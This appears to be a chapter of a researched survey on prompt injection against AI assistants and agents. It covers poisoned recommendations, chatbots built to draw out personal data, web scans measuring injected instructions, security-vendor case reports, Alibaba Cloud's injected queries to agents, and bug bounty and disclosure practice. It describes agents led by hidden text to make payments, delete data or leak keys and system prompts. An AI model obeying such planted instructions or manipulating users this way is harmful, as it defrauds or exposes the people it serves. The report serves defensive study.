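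Still, this is one of the few attacks on assistants' answers with clear evidence of use outside a laboratory. It could be widespread without anyone complaining, because someone who buys slightly worse accounting software on an assistant's recommendation probably won't notice, unlike a person who loses money to a false support line, who eventually will.

Microsoft said that in its products it filters known injection patterns, separates the user's instructions from outside content, lets users see and delete memories, and monitors for new attacks. It did not say which of these protections it had added in response to the study, but reported that several earlier attacks on Copilot no longer worked.

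As with Reprompt, separating instructions from content is unlikely to help much. Waiting for visitors to press Enter may not help either, because they want a summary and will press it. Before they do, they can see the instruction if they read the prompt to the end.

Google has faced similar manipulation of its AI search answers through planted web content, and responded with new spam rules, according to eWeek.

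### Chatbots that draw out personal information

Attackers sometimes control the whole chatbot. In October 2026, *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people into installing malware* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that attackers had created a custom GPT on OpenAI's own site called "Plus 5.6", named to sound like an official model. It sent users to a fake security check that told them to run a harmful command on their computers, much like the shared chat pages that spread malware.

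A dishonest chatbot can also ask users for information, as Rehberger's tic-tac-toe GPT did in 2023. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025), presented at the USENIX Security conference, reports a randomised trial of how well this works. The researchers analysed the conversations of 502 people recruited online.

Each participant talked to one of 12 chatbots, covering every combination of three freely available models and four ways of behaving. Participants could choose any topic and knew only that the study concerned their experience with a chatbot. Afterwards, the researchers explained the study's real purpose and let them withdraw their data. Software counted the personal details in each conversation, and its results agreed closely with a researcher's coding of 60 conversations.

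| Chatbot | How it behaved | Personal details it obtained | How users judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Had no instruction to ask | Almost none | Low privacy risk |
| Direct | Asked openly | The most, level with the user-benefit chatbot | Riskier and less trustworthy than the benign one |
| User-benefit | Helped first, then asked | The most, level with the direct chatbot | Riskier and less trustworthy than the benign one |
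| Reciprocal | Helped, offered sympathy and relatable stories, and asked | Fewer than those two, but far more than the benign one | As trustworthy as the benign one |

People most often gave their age, hobbies and country, followed by their gender, nationality and job title. Health conditions and income came up less often.

The benign chatbot rarely asked for anything personal, so comparing the malicious chatbots with it mainly shows that people answer when a chatbot asks. A better comparison is with a form that offered people a more personalised chat in return for personal details. Only 24% of people gave any details on the form, compared with more than 90% of those who talked to a malicious chatbot.

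The three malicious chatbots asked for personal details about equally often, so differences between them are better evidence of how the chatbots' manner affected people. People expressed discomfort in about a third of conversations with the direct chatbot and a fifth of those with the user-benefit one. One participant felt "interrogated". Nobody reported discomfort with the reciprocal chatbot, although a few people found its stories artificial.

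Many of the users who felt uncomfortable lied to the chatbots. Zhan and colleagues confirmed 40 cases of false details, mostly by comparing conversations with the recruitment site's data on the participants. In 33 of these cases the participant had talked to the direct or user-benefit chatbot, and in only four to the reciprocal one. They call the reciprocal approach the most effective, which is true for an attacker who prefers honest answers from an unsuspecting person to a larger number of doubtful ones.

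The largest of the three models obtained more from users than the two smaller ones did. Users felt it asked for too much, but did not rate it as riskier or less trustworthy. If this pattern continues, today's far more capable models would be even better at such conversations, though a test of three older models isn't enough to establish that.

Each participant had a single conversation and may have trusted a university study more than they would trust a stranger's chatbot. However, they said they would be about as willing to give the same information to a commercial assistant such as ChatGPT.

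### Do people believe an assistant more than a web page?

Permiso argues that an attacker's text "inherits the trust of the assistant" once it appears in a summary. This is plausible, but Permiso did not test it on users, and the most relevant large experiment is evidence against it.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults answers to questions on subjects such as vaccines, inflation and gun control. They presented the same information to some people as AI-generated and to others as ordinary search results. On average, people trusted the information less and were less willing to share it when they thought it came from AI. The difference in trust failed one of the study's robustness checks, but the difference in sharing held up. The experiment found no evidence that an AI label makes people trust a claim more on average.

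The average may not apply to the likely victims, however. Participants who often used AI trusted the AI answers more than the others did, and frequent users are presumably also the people who ask AI to summarize their email. Participants who trusted the answers more also spent less time on them.

People trust an assistant differently when they talk with it than when they read a single answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability, discuss five of them with an adviser, and then answer those five again. The AI adviser always argued for the right answer in some groups and for the wrong one in others.

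When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, an adviser that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that was always wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% for the adviser that was always right and 48% for the one that was always wrong, but the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive. In another experiment, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

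The questions were deliberately difficult. In a preliminary test, people got 47% of them right, slightly worse than guessing between the two options, so participants had little knowledge to help them resist misleading answers. People know more about their own bank accounts than about probability puzzles, but they can't easily check a false security warning for themselves, and they may not learn it was false until the money is gone.

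People can recognise some false content without help. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026), readers rated an accurate AI conversation about health as more credible than two pseudoscientific ones, one moderate and one extreme. They rated the two pseudoscientific conversations about the same, and their willingness to share did not differ significantly among the three.

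The two larger studies are compatible if people are wary of AI in general but can be persuaded once an assistant starts explaining. Jones and colleagues found that a conversation persuaded people much more than a one-line hint giving the same answer. An email summary falls somewhere between a hint and a conversation. None of these experiments tested a warning about the reader's own account, or compared a summary with the email it summarized. Companies that already send staff harmless phishing emails as a drill could test this by showing half the staff the same warning in an AI summary and counting how many people in each group respond.

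### Helping the reader judge an answer

Link warnings can stop a user from opening a known phishing page, but not from calling a phone number, scanning a QR code with another device or changing a supplier's payment details.

Li and Aral found that adding references made people trust AI answers more, and that broken or invented references raised trust as much as valid ones. Showing sources could therefore make a manipulated answer more convincing. It would be especially unhelpful with a poisoned recommendation, because the sources would include the company that planted the instruction.

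Showing where each statement came from would be more useful. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), users disagreed about whether an answer needed one source or ten, but wanted to see exactly which information supported a claim. Figueroa similarly proposed that Gemini visually separate its own words from material taken from an email, and let users ask why a line was there. A password warning marked as the words of an unknown sender would be much less convincing. The marking would have to come from software the attacker can't influence, since a model that repeats a false warning might also attribute it to Google. Marking statements this way is difficult when the model paraphrases its sources.

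Some assistants can also mark each part of an answer with a confidence level. In Li and Aral's experiment, these marks reduced trust, even when they showed high confidence in some passages. More caution might protect some readers, but the marks don't identify attacks, because a model could assign high confidence to a false claim in an email it has just read.

Users can remove a planted recommendation through memory controls, but only if they look for it. Microsoft advises people to check their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. However, a note that a well-known financial website is trustworthy might not look suspicious, and Dots users can't inspect individual memories. After the ChatGPT memory attack, Rehberger recommended that assistants ask users before saving a memory, which would let them decide while they still remember which button they clicked.

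Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references, which might reveal the planted memory. But the user is then relying on the assistant whose judgement is in doubt, and the references may make the answer more persuasive.

Much of the remaining advice to users is to be careful in general. Microsoft tells them to hover over AI links before clicking and to treat these links as cautiously as software downloads. eWeek recommends asking ChatGPT to summarise only pages from trustworthy sites, which would rule out many of the pages people want summarised.

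General explanations of how AI answers work have not reliably made readers more cautious. Li and Aral showed some participants Google's own explanation of its AI answers, including their drawbacks. It had no effect on average trust, and it increased trust among people who had never used generative AI. In a study by Jones and colleagues, participants learned to doubt a bad adviser only when they found out promptly that it had been wrong. Training could imitate this by showing people a false summary of an email and then the email itself.

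Zhan and colleagues favour teaching people how a friendly chatbot can draw out information, but argue that users shouldn't bear the whole burden. They also want app stores to audit chatbots, and want future tools to alert people to what they are disclosing. The audits would be more valuable than the alerts, because the reciprocal chatbot succeeded by giving its users no reason to feel they needed an alert.

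To counter false warnings, Figueroa advises organisations to teach staff that a Gemini summary is never an official security alert. Staff who follow this rule don't have to judge whether a warning looks genuine, and can check the account by opening its settings directly, without using any number or link in the summary.

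## What threat reports have found in real use, 2025 to 2026

Figueroa and Permiso showed that an attacker could put a false warning into an assistant's summary, but they reported no real victims. Most published prompt injections are demonstrations of this kind. For example, Check Point had ChatGPT fetch email from a Gmail account in its own test.

A demonstration shows that a product can fail. Hostile text on a live website or in someone's inbox shows that somebody outside a laboratory has tried an attack, but assistants may never have read the text or may have ignored it. Harm is harder to establish, because an investigator has to find a user whose assistant obeyed the text and who lost money or data as a result. Threat reports often don't distinguish clearly between these three findings, and accounts of the reports are even less clear.

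### A sandbox test recorded as a financial loss

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two scams the security company found on live websites. One site posed as documentation for a programming library and contained hidden instructions for AI agents to buy a $3 developer licence to fix an error. The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and included instructions for models to treat it as the official site.

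Zscaler tested both sites on an agent it had built. For the licence scam, the agent could browse and make payments without a spending limit, but it ran in a sandbox with no real money. It paid when running on 4 of the 26 models tested. In the DeBank test, no model accepted the fake site if it could also see the real one. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site when it had other web sources but not the official site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when it saw only the fake page.

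Zscaler concluded that its tests demonstrated "measurable real-world impact". The websites were real, but the payments were simulated, and Zscaler identified no outside agent that had paid the scammers. The cryptocurrency wallet on the first site had received money, but in larger amounts than the site asked for, so Zscaler suspected that the scammers had used it before. The site also showed its payment options to human visitors, so even a payment of the right amount would not prove that an agent had made it.

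The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that runs a public monitor of AI incidents, nevertheless has an entry that lists financial losses from the two campaigns. The entry, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), classes the harm as "realized, not just potential". AI wrote the entry, and the OECD warns that it does not represent the organisation's official views, but any count of the monitor's incidents will still include a theft that nobody has confirmed.

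News coverage can also mistake attempted injections for successful ones. Freestone (2026) wrote in *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* that Google and the security company Forcepoint had reported injections being "executed against production AI systems". But Google had searched an archive of web pages, which can reveal an attempt but not whether any assistant obeyed it.

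### Google's scan of the public web

Google published that search in April 2026. It used Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages, and filtered the pages in three stages. Software first looked for phrases common in prompt injections. Gemini then classified each suspicious passage by its intent and by whether it fit the page's subject. Finally, people reviewed the results. The later stages were necessary because most of the initial matches came from research papers, blog posts and articles about prompt injection.

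Google sorted most of what remained into six categories:

- Pranks, such as making an assistant change its tone.
- Guidance from site owners who wanted AI summaries to include useful context.
- Promotion of a business in AI answers.
- Attempts to keep AI agents away, including one that led them to a page that never finished loading.
- Data theft.
- Destruction, such as commands to delete the files on a user's computer.

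Google called only the last two malicious. It found few attempts at data theft, and the example it gave was a site owner's experiment. It saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025, and it thought the destructive command it examined was unlikely to work. Google concluded that attackers were experimenting and that their attacks had limited sophistication.

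The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no totals, so the rise could mean a few extra pages or many. The scan also left out most social media, which Common Crawl does not collect. Google said it would study social media separately. It expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, because agents are now more valuable targets and attackers can use AI to automate their work.

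### How common injections are on web pages

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) reported the totals that Google had not. They searched for 3,963 phrases in about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, or 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They then checked the matches to exclude tutorials, news articles and other harmless uses.

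A search of Common Crawl returned 27,860 matches, of which 12,075 were confirmed as injections. These were on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. Google found that malicious injections grew by 32%. Even if all injections had grown that much since the search, only about one page in 94,000 would contain one.

The paper's larger total of 15,387 injections includes 3,312 from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. The researchers searched both for the suspicious phrases, so these cases add examples of what injections look like but can't be used to estimate how common they are.

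The Common Crawl figure is a lower bound. A keyword search finds only the phrases on its list, so it misses unfamiliar wording, most other languages, disguised text and instructions inside images. The archive also lacks many pages that require a login, and a hostile site could show its injection only to AI agents and give the crawler a harmless page.

A lower bound is also valid only if the confirmed cases are real. The researchers accepted every match in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page, as real because such phrases have no ordinary use there. The assumption is reasonable, but it matters because headers contained about half of all the injections.

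### Who places them, and why

Website owners had placed 78.4% of the injections. Another 20.1% were in material that other people had supplied to a site, such as job advertisements, and only 1.4% were in comments and similar contributions. Injections like the hostile Reddit comment that Brave used against Comet are therefore rare in this collection, although they probably look rarer than they are because the collection lacks social media.

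People also reuse the same texts. Khodayari and colleagues grouped the injections into 363 templates, 54 of which accounted for 95% of cases. The most common template, an instruction for a model to return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times.

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted work | 4,093 |
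| Find out whether a visitor is an AI bot | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, website or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

These counts add up to more than 15,387 because some injections had several purposes. Of the 13 aimed at data theft, nine were meant to extract the system prompt and four to extract secrets. Site owners wrote most of the others to target the automated programs that collect web pages for AI companies, because they objected to the collection. A person who asks an assistant to summarise such a page may get a worse answer, but isn't the intended target.

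Many of these texts had been online for some time. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection in that copy. This figure covers only pages that still had injections in October 2025, so it leaves out any injections that site owners had already removed. When the researchers rechecked injections in the ordinary elements of web pages in January 2026, about a third were gone.

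### How often models obeyed them

To find out whether the injections worked, Khodayari and colleagues selected 100 different ones and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. They gave each model every page in four formats, making 5,200 trials, and checked all the answers by hand. The models followed the injection in 81 trials, or 1.6%.

The often-quoted rate of 8%, about 24 of 300 trials, is for three small models that received the page as plain text. Plain text removes the formatting that would have shown the models that a passage was hidden from human readers. The two closed commercial models obeyed in 5 of 800 trials across all formats.

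Some of the low rates came from models that failed to answer. When the researchers supplied everything the server had sent, models followed the injected instruction in only 0.2% of trials but produced errors in 25.8%, because many pages were too long for them. In six trials, a model pointed out the injected instruction but still followed it.

If one page in 124,000 contains an injection and models follow 1.6% of them, an assistant browsing at random would follow roughly one injection per eight million pages. Since so few of the injections were designed to obtain data, the result would usually be a spoiled summary.

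But agents don't visit pages at random. The operator of the fake licence site filled it with search terms for one programming library, so an agent looking for help with that library was far more likely to find it. The trials also only tested models without tools on writing summaries, so they are weak evidence about agents that can send mail or make purchases, or about text that an attacker has refined against a particular product.

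### What security companies see and sell

In March 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described 12 live cases of injection found in data that its systems collect about web pages. The pages contained hidden or inconspicuous text with instructions for agents, for example to buy running shoes, send $5,000 through PayPal, write only positive reviews of a spa, or delete a database.

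The most common aim in Unit 42's cases, at 28.6%, was to make a model produce irrelevant output, which fits the findings of Khodayari and colleagues. But Unit 42 classed 14.2% of its cases as attempts to destroy data, while injected commands, the closest category in the other study, made up about 1%. Unit 42 also found that 37.8% of its injections were in visible text, while Khodayari and colleagues found that nearly all of theirs were invisible to readers. Unit 42 didn't say how many pages its percentages came from, so it's hard to tell how typical its collection is.

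Unit 42 rated severity by what the attacker wanted, because it had little evidence of which methods succeeded. Under this system, a hidden line telling an AI to delete a database is "critical" even if no assistant would obey it. Google judged a similarly crude command unlikely to succeed. The two judgements are compatible, but a customer who reads only the severity rating could easily assume the attack is likely to work.

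Unit 42's most prominent case was a page selling military glasses with a fake discount. The page contained 24 separate attempts to persuade an AI ad checker to approve it. Unit 42 described this as the first real-world "bypass" of AI ad review, but said it knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked against a deployed ad checker. If the attempt succeeded, the victims would be shoppers who trusted the advertisement, whether or not they used an AI assistant.

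Forcepoint published its own cases in April. Sewani writes in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* that an agent that reads a poisoned page executes the instructions as legitimate commands. The 5,200 trials suggest that this is far from automatic. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reports that the instructions were meant to make agents commit financial fraud, destroy data or steal the keys that programs use to access online services. Sewani told the magazine that the danger depends on the AI's privileges, and that a browser assistant that can only summarise is "low-risk". This is mostly right, although a reader can still lose money by following a false payment instruction in a summary.

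Web scans can't find attacks sent by email, such as the phishing campaign that Mascellino reported in October 2026. Barracuda, which sells email security, can find them, but its evidence doesn't show how many assistants they manipulated.

| Publisher | What it can observe | What it sells |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Archived public web pages | Gemini and security products |
| Khodayari and colleagues | Archived public web pages and server responses | Nothing, as academic and independent researchers |
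| Unit 42 | Web pages in Palo Alto Networks' telemetry | Web filtering and AI security |
| Zscaler | Live scam sites and its own tests | Cloud security |
| Forcepoint | Live websites | Data security |
| Barracuda | Emails | Email security |

A commercial interest gives a company a reason to emphasise the worst cases, but it doesn't make the findings false, and Unit 42 and Zscaler published the sites' addresses so that others could check them. The companies' findings also overlap, so adding them together would exaggerate the problem. For example, the website selling running shoes is on both Unit 42's list and Zscaler's.

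Some signs suggest that people have begun to produce injections systematically. Zscaler traced ten GitHub repositories, each linked to a similar website, to the operator of the licence scam. The attacker behind the military glasses page had numbered and labelled the different methods in its code. Google found promotional instructions that seemed to come from an automated marketing program. These cases point to reusable methods and perhaps to specialised tools, but they are weak evidence of a criminal trade like the one in infostealers.

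### Alibaba Cloud's questions to its customers' agents

Established companies also inject prompts. The businesses that planted recommendations behind "Summarize with AI" buttons wanted publicity, but in December 2026 a cloud provider admitted asking its customers' agents for information about them.

The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that a developer in China was using an agent with Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool. After about an hour, his requests to several services began to fail. Some returned a long English text addressed to the agent, which asked for:

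- his login name, public IP address and the email address attached to his code
- the address of his project's code repository
- the agent's name and model
- the agent's task, instructions, limits and available tools.

He had not provided any of this, and his requests did not require it. He checked that the response came over a connection with a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's domain, and found nothing on his computer that could have altered the traffic. He ran these checks on his own computer, and another forum user could not reproduce the behaviour.

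On 2 December, Alibaba Cloud confirmed that the text was its own. It said the agent's frequent requests had triggered a measure against automated abuse, and that it would use the details only for security. It promised to take such measures in future only with conclusive evidence of malicious use, and to stop sending them as prompts. It did not explain why a single request could also produce the text, although the developer's earlier heavy use may have had a lasting effect. It also did not say whether any agent had sent the information, and The Hacker News found no evidence that one had.

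Alibaba Cloud's purpose resembles that of the 3,096 injections that Khodayari and colleagues classed as attempts to identify AI bots. Some of those also told the bot to contact an outside address. But website owners are usually trying to identify uninvited visitors, whereas Alibaba Cloud was questioning the agent of a customer using its official tool. It could have blocked the requests and asked the customer about them directly.

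The case also shows a limit of judging text by its source. An agent that trusted messages from its user's cloud provider would have had good reason to trust this one, because the certificate proved that Alibaba Cloud had sent it. But the certificate did not prove that the user would want the agent to answer.

### Do the losses match the warnings?

Google, Khodayari and colleagues, Unit 42 and Zscaler found many prompt injection attempts, but none identified a user who lost money or data because an assistant obeyed one. Losses through stolen accounts and malware are much better documented. Anthropic refunded charges on hijacked Claude accounts, browser extensions copied real conversations, and the attackers who compromised Nx published their victims' secrets. Judging by the known cases, infostealers and dishonest extensions posed a greater risk to assistant users in 2025 and 2026 than hidden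 text on web pages did.

Researchers have repeatedly shown that prompt injection can cause serious harm, so warnings about it are still justified. But the evidence doesn't support claims that attackers are already using it to rob users on a large scale.

Some harm has probably gone unrecorded. A web scan can find a hostile page but can't show which assistants later read it. The companies that run the assistants are better able to find out, but they publish little about successful attacks. Microsoft said it knew of no exploitation of its Copilot flaws, but that rules out only exploitation it could have detected. Users may see even less, since an attack like ShadowLeak might leave no trace on their computers.

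Even people who notice a loss may not connect it with an assistant. An employee who pays a false invoice after reading an AI summary will probably report invoice fraud, and the bank may never hear about the summary. Someone whose agent buys an unnecessary $3 licence may mistake the charge for a normal expense.

These gaps make the harm impossible to measure, but they don't justify assuming that it is large. Investigators have traced other attacks to AI products. Huntress, for example, linked a Mac infection to a shared ChatGPT conversation. If injections were regularly emptying people's accounts, investigators would probably have traced a few of those thefts too. Google's simpler explanation for the shortage of serious attacks is that criminals weigh effort against reward, and injections used to be difficult and unreliable.

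That calculation may be changing now that OpenAI's customers have agents that stay signed in to their accounts and can make purchases with their approval. Google, Unit 42, and Khodayari and colleagues collected their evidence before OpenAI launched these agents, called Dots, in September 2026, so the lack of confirmed losses mostly describes assistants with less access. To learn whether the newer agents are safer than critics fear, the public would need the companies that run them to report how many users injections have harmed and how they looked for those cases.

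## How flaws are reported, rewarded and made public, 2023 to 2026

Companies' rules for reporting flaws influence which flaws outside researchers look for, how long they wait before publishing and whether users hear about a flaw at all. The rules come from ordinary software security and are poorly suited to prompt injection.

### Why prompt injection makes an awkward bug report

A good report of an ordinary software flaw lists steps that cause the same failure every time. The developer follows the steps, writes a patch and releases a new version, and customers can check whether they have it.

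Prompt injection flaws can be hard to reproduce. Brown and Jaycox (2024) explain in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that a language model may respond differently to the same text under identical conditions. Its response can also change with the system prompt, the earlier messages or further training. Google's staff sometimes couldn't reproduce a flaw even from a well-written report with a clear video. They then didn't know whether they had made a mistake, the researcher had made one, or the attack worked only about once in a hundred attempts.

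If an attack works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, staff would need to try it about 300 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. A criminal who sends it to 10,000 people could still find it worthwhile.

It is also hard to tell when a flaw has been fixed. Blocking one malicious text or one outbound channel often leaves others that still work, as Microsoft's repeated fixes to Copilot showed. It can therefore be unclear whether a second report describes a new flaw or the old one in different words. The distinction matters because Google rewards only the first person to report a flaw.

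Companies run most assistants on their own servers and can change them without giving users a new version number. A fix therefore protects everyone at once, but outsiders can't easily tell what changed, as Rehberger found with Microsoft's repairs to Bing Chat and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Brown and Jaycox add that a flaw can disappear and later return as a model's training changes.

### What the bounty programmes pay for

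OpenAI opened its first public bug bounty on 11 April 2023, two days after Rehberger reported the ChatGPT image leak. It offered $200 to $20,000 for security flaws but excluded problems with the model's behaviour, which OpenAI said were not separate bugs that a developer could fix directly. This exclusion helps explain why OpenAI closed Rehberger's 2024 report about false memories as a model safety issue.

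In October, Google (2023) published reward criteria that focused on harm to a victim. Researchers could earn a reward for a prompt injection that the victim couldn't see and that changed the victim's account or assets, or for an injection into a tool whose output directly affected decisions about users. Google excluded jailbreaks and factual errors in a person's own session, and any issue it already knew about.

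Brown and Jaycox give three reasons for excluding jailbreaks. A jailbreak usually affects only the session of the person using it, so its impact on users is hard to judge. Staff can't easily tell whether two jailbreaks are duplicates. There may also be infinitely many jailbreaks, so fixing them all may be impossible. The last two reasons apply almost as well to prompt injection, but the first doesn't, because an indirect injection has an obvious victim.

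Researchers told Google that they wanted a wider scope. Google made no promises but planned to give some of the researchers grants to study jailbreaks and help it work out how to assess and compare them.

In its first year, the programme received more than 140 reports about generative AI and paid over $50,000. About one report in six led to a product change, a similar rate to Google's other bounty programmes. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) puts the total paid by October 2025 at more than $430,000. Much of the increase seems to have come from an invitation-only event in Tokyo that April, which produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. These totals are rounded and may not count exactly the same payments, but they suggest that a small group of invited researchers earned most of the money.

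In October 2025 Google launched a separate reward programme for AI flaws. It divided its products into three tiers, with Search, Gemini and the main Workspace apps at the top. Researchers can earn up to $20,000 for reporting an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a top-tier product, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that bonuses can raise this to $30,000. For attacks that steal sensitive data, the maximum is $15,000 in the top two tiers and $10,000 in the third.

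SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* states that prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues are outside the programme's scope. Taken literally, excluding prompt injections would contradict the programme's rewards for altering or stealing a victim's data, since prompt injection is a common way to do both. Google justified the exclusion as a rule about content, so it probably meant only injections that affect nothing beyond what the model says. It has since paid for reports of prompt injection flaws in two of its coding tools.

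Google wants people to report content problems through the feedback feature in each product. Kotsovinos and Flynn explain that this records the model version and the user's context, which staff need to diagnose the model's behaviour and improve its training. This is a reasonable approach, since flaws can be hard to reproduce. But researchers get no reward for reporting this way, and those who have spent weeks on a problem may expect more.

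On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) introduced a second programme, the Safety Bug Bounty, for harmful flaws that don't count as security vulnerabilities. It covers attacks in which an attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful. The attack must work at least 50% of the time. The programme excludes jailbreaks, although OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes for particular kinds, such as those involving biological risks. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* puts the maximum reward at $7,500, for severe and consistently reproducible problems reported with clear suggestions for fixing them.

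The 50% threshold saves OpenAI's staff a lot of work, because an attack that works half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. But the threshold excludes some dangerous attacks. A text that works 20% of the time could hijack about 200 agents if 1,000 of them read it under similar conditions.

The threshold is also imprecise, because OpenAI's announcement doesn't say how many attempts a researcher must make. In ten independent attempts, an attack with a true success rate of 40% would reach the threshold 37% of the time, and one with a rate of 60% would miss it 17% of the time. The threshold also gives researchers a reason to refine an unreliable attack before they report it, which delays the warning to OpenAI.

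Microsoft began offering up to $15,000 for flaws in Bing's AI features in October 2023. In December 2025 it said that critical flaws affecting any of its online services would qualify for a reward, even if the faulty code came from another company. Anthropic takes reports through HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. Unlike Google's public programme, it has also paid for jailbreaks. In August 2024 it offered up to $15,000 for jailbreaks that worked across many dangerous subjects.

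| Programme | Injections it rewards | Maximum for such a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Google, October 2025 | Those that change a victim's account or data, or leak sensitive data | $20,000 before bonuses |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Those that hijack a victim's agent at least half the time and cause harm | $7,500 |
| Meta's Muse programme, September 2026 | Those that succeed against a single user | $130,000 |

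Meta's much higher maximum may reflect how much a personal agent can access. These are maximums, however, and researchers can't know in advance how a company will rate a flaw. Anthropic paid nothing for Ayush Paul's report of the Claude data leak, saying it had already found the problem, according to Willison. Companies normally pay only for new findings, but outsiders usually can't check what a company already knew.

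### The dispute over Antigravity's known issues

The rule against paying for known problems caused an argument in November 2025, when Google released Antigravity, a program in which AI agents help write software. Google had based it on code licensed from the start-up Windsurf. Rehberger had reported flaws to Windsurf in May, and he then found many of them in Antigravity too.

Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* reports that Google started publicly listing known issues after researchers began reporting them. The list had two broad entries, one for stealing data through prompt injection and one for running commands the same way. Willison's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* (2025) notes that Google was working on fixes but that reports of these issues were not eligible for rewards.

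The security company Mindgard reported a different problem, in which a hostile project could leave behind code that ran whenever the user started Antigravity, even after reinstalling it. Mindgard's *Forced Descent* (2025) gives these dates:

| Date in November 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 | Google releases Antigravity |
| 19 | Mindgard reports the flaw |
| 21 | Google closes the report as intended behaviour and a known issue, then reopens it after Mindgard objects |
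| 25 | Mindgard finds that Google has widened the wording of its list, and publishes |
| 25 | Google says it has passed the report to the product team |

Google's first assessment was that the flaw was not severe enough for a reward, but a panel had still to decide.

Mindgard argued that neither version of the list covered its finding. It has a good case, because in the entry on running commands Google asked researchers to file a report if the problem occurred with automatic commands switched off, and Mindgard's attack worked with them off. Its claim that Google was deliberately leaving the flaw unfixed is weaker, because Google had reopened the report four days before Mindgard published. Mindgard had waited only six days after reporting the flaw, and it released technical details when, by its own account, no setting could protect users.

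A public list of unfixed problems helps customers decide whether to wait before using a product. But an entry as broad as data theft through prompt injection also covers methods nobody has found yet, so researchers have less reason to look for them.

Google did pay for a report of a later injection flaw in Antigravity. Pillar Security reported it on 6 January 2026, and Google fixed it on 28 February. CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google's Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox* reports that the flaw let an attacker run code even in Secure Mode, the product's strictest setting. Secure Mode was supposed to prevent this, which may have made the failure easier to classify as a bug than a model's general tendency to follow hostile text is.

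### When a hosted service gets a CVE number

A CVE entry usually lists which versions of a program are unsafe. When a company repairs a flaw on its own servers, customers have nothing to install, and cloud companies traditionally didn't announce such repairs.

Microsoft said in June 2024 that it would start issuing CVE numbers for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers didn't have to do anything. EchoLeak therefore received a number in 2025 although Microsoft had already fixed it, and so did SearchLeak in 2026.

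Even after a flaw is fixed, a company can use these entries to check its records for signs of an earlier theft, and customers can see how often a product has had serious problems. But Microsoft's commitment covers only flaws that Microsoft itself rates as critical, so it may still fix less serious ones without telling anyone.

### Payments without public warnings

Customers choose which version of some tools to run, so the argument that they have nothing to install doesn't apply to those tools. In April 2026 Aonan Guan, a security engineer, disclosed injection flaws in three such tools, which he had studied with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. The tools run agents on GitHub, where programmers store and discuss code. A stranger's comment or title could make an agent reveal the secret keys that a software project uses to access other services.

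SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports the payments and responses:

| Tool | Payment | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | $100 | Rated the flaw critical and blocked one of the agent's tools |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | $1,337 | Added safety instructions to the system prompt |
| GitHub Copilot Agent | $500 | Called the problem a known architectural limitation |

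Guan considered the repairs incomplete. Anthropic's agent still had more tools than it needed to review code, and Google's agent had the same tools as before. He thought a modified version of his attack on Anthropic's agent would still work, but he had not attempted a full bypass of the fix.

None of the companies issued a CVE number or a public advisory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. Anthropic received its report in October 2025 and paid a bounty the following month. It also raised the flaw's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 and updated the security section of its documentation. GitHub first replied that the issue was known and that it couldn't reproduce it, then paid in March 2026.

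The missing warnings are a more serious problem than the private bounties, which are common and not suspicious in themselves. Businesses use automatic scanners that compare their software with the CVE catalogue, and a scanner can't flag a flaw that has no entry. A team using an older version of one of the affected tools might never learn that it needed to update. Anthropic's documentation could help people who happened to reread it, but it didn't alert existing users to a flaw that Anthropic had rated critical.

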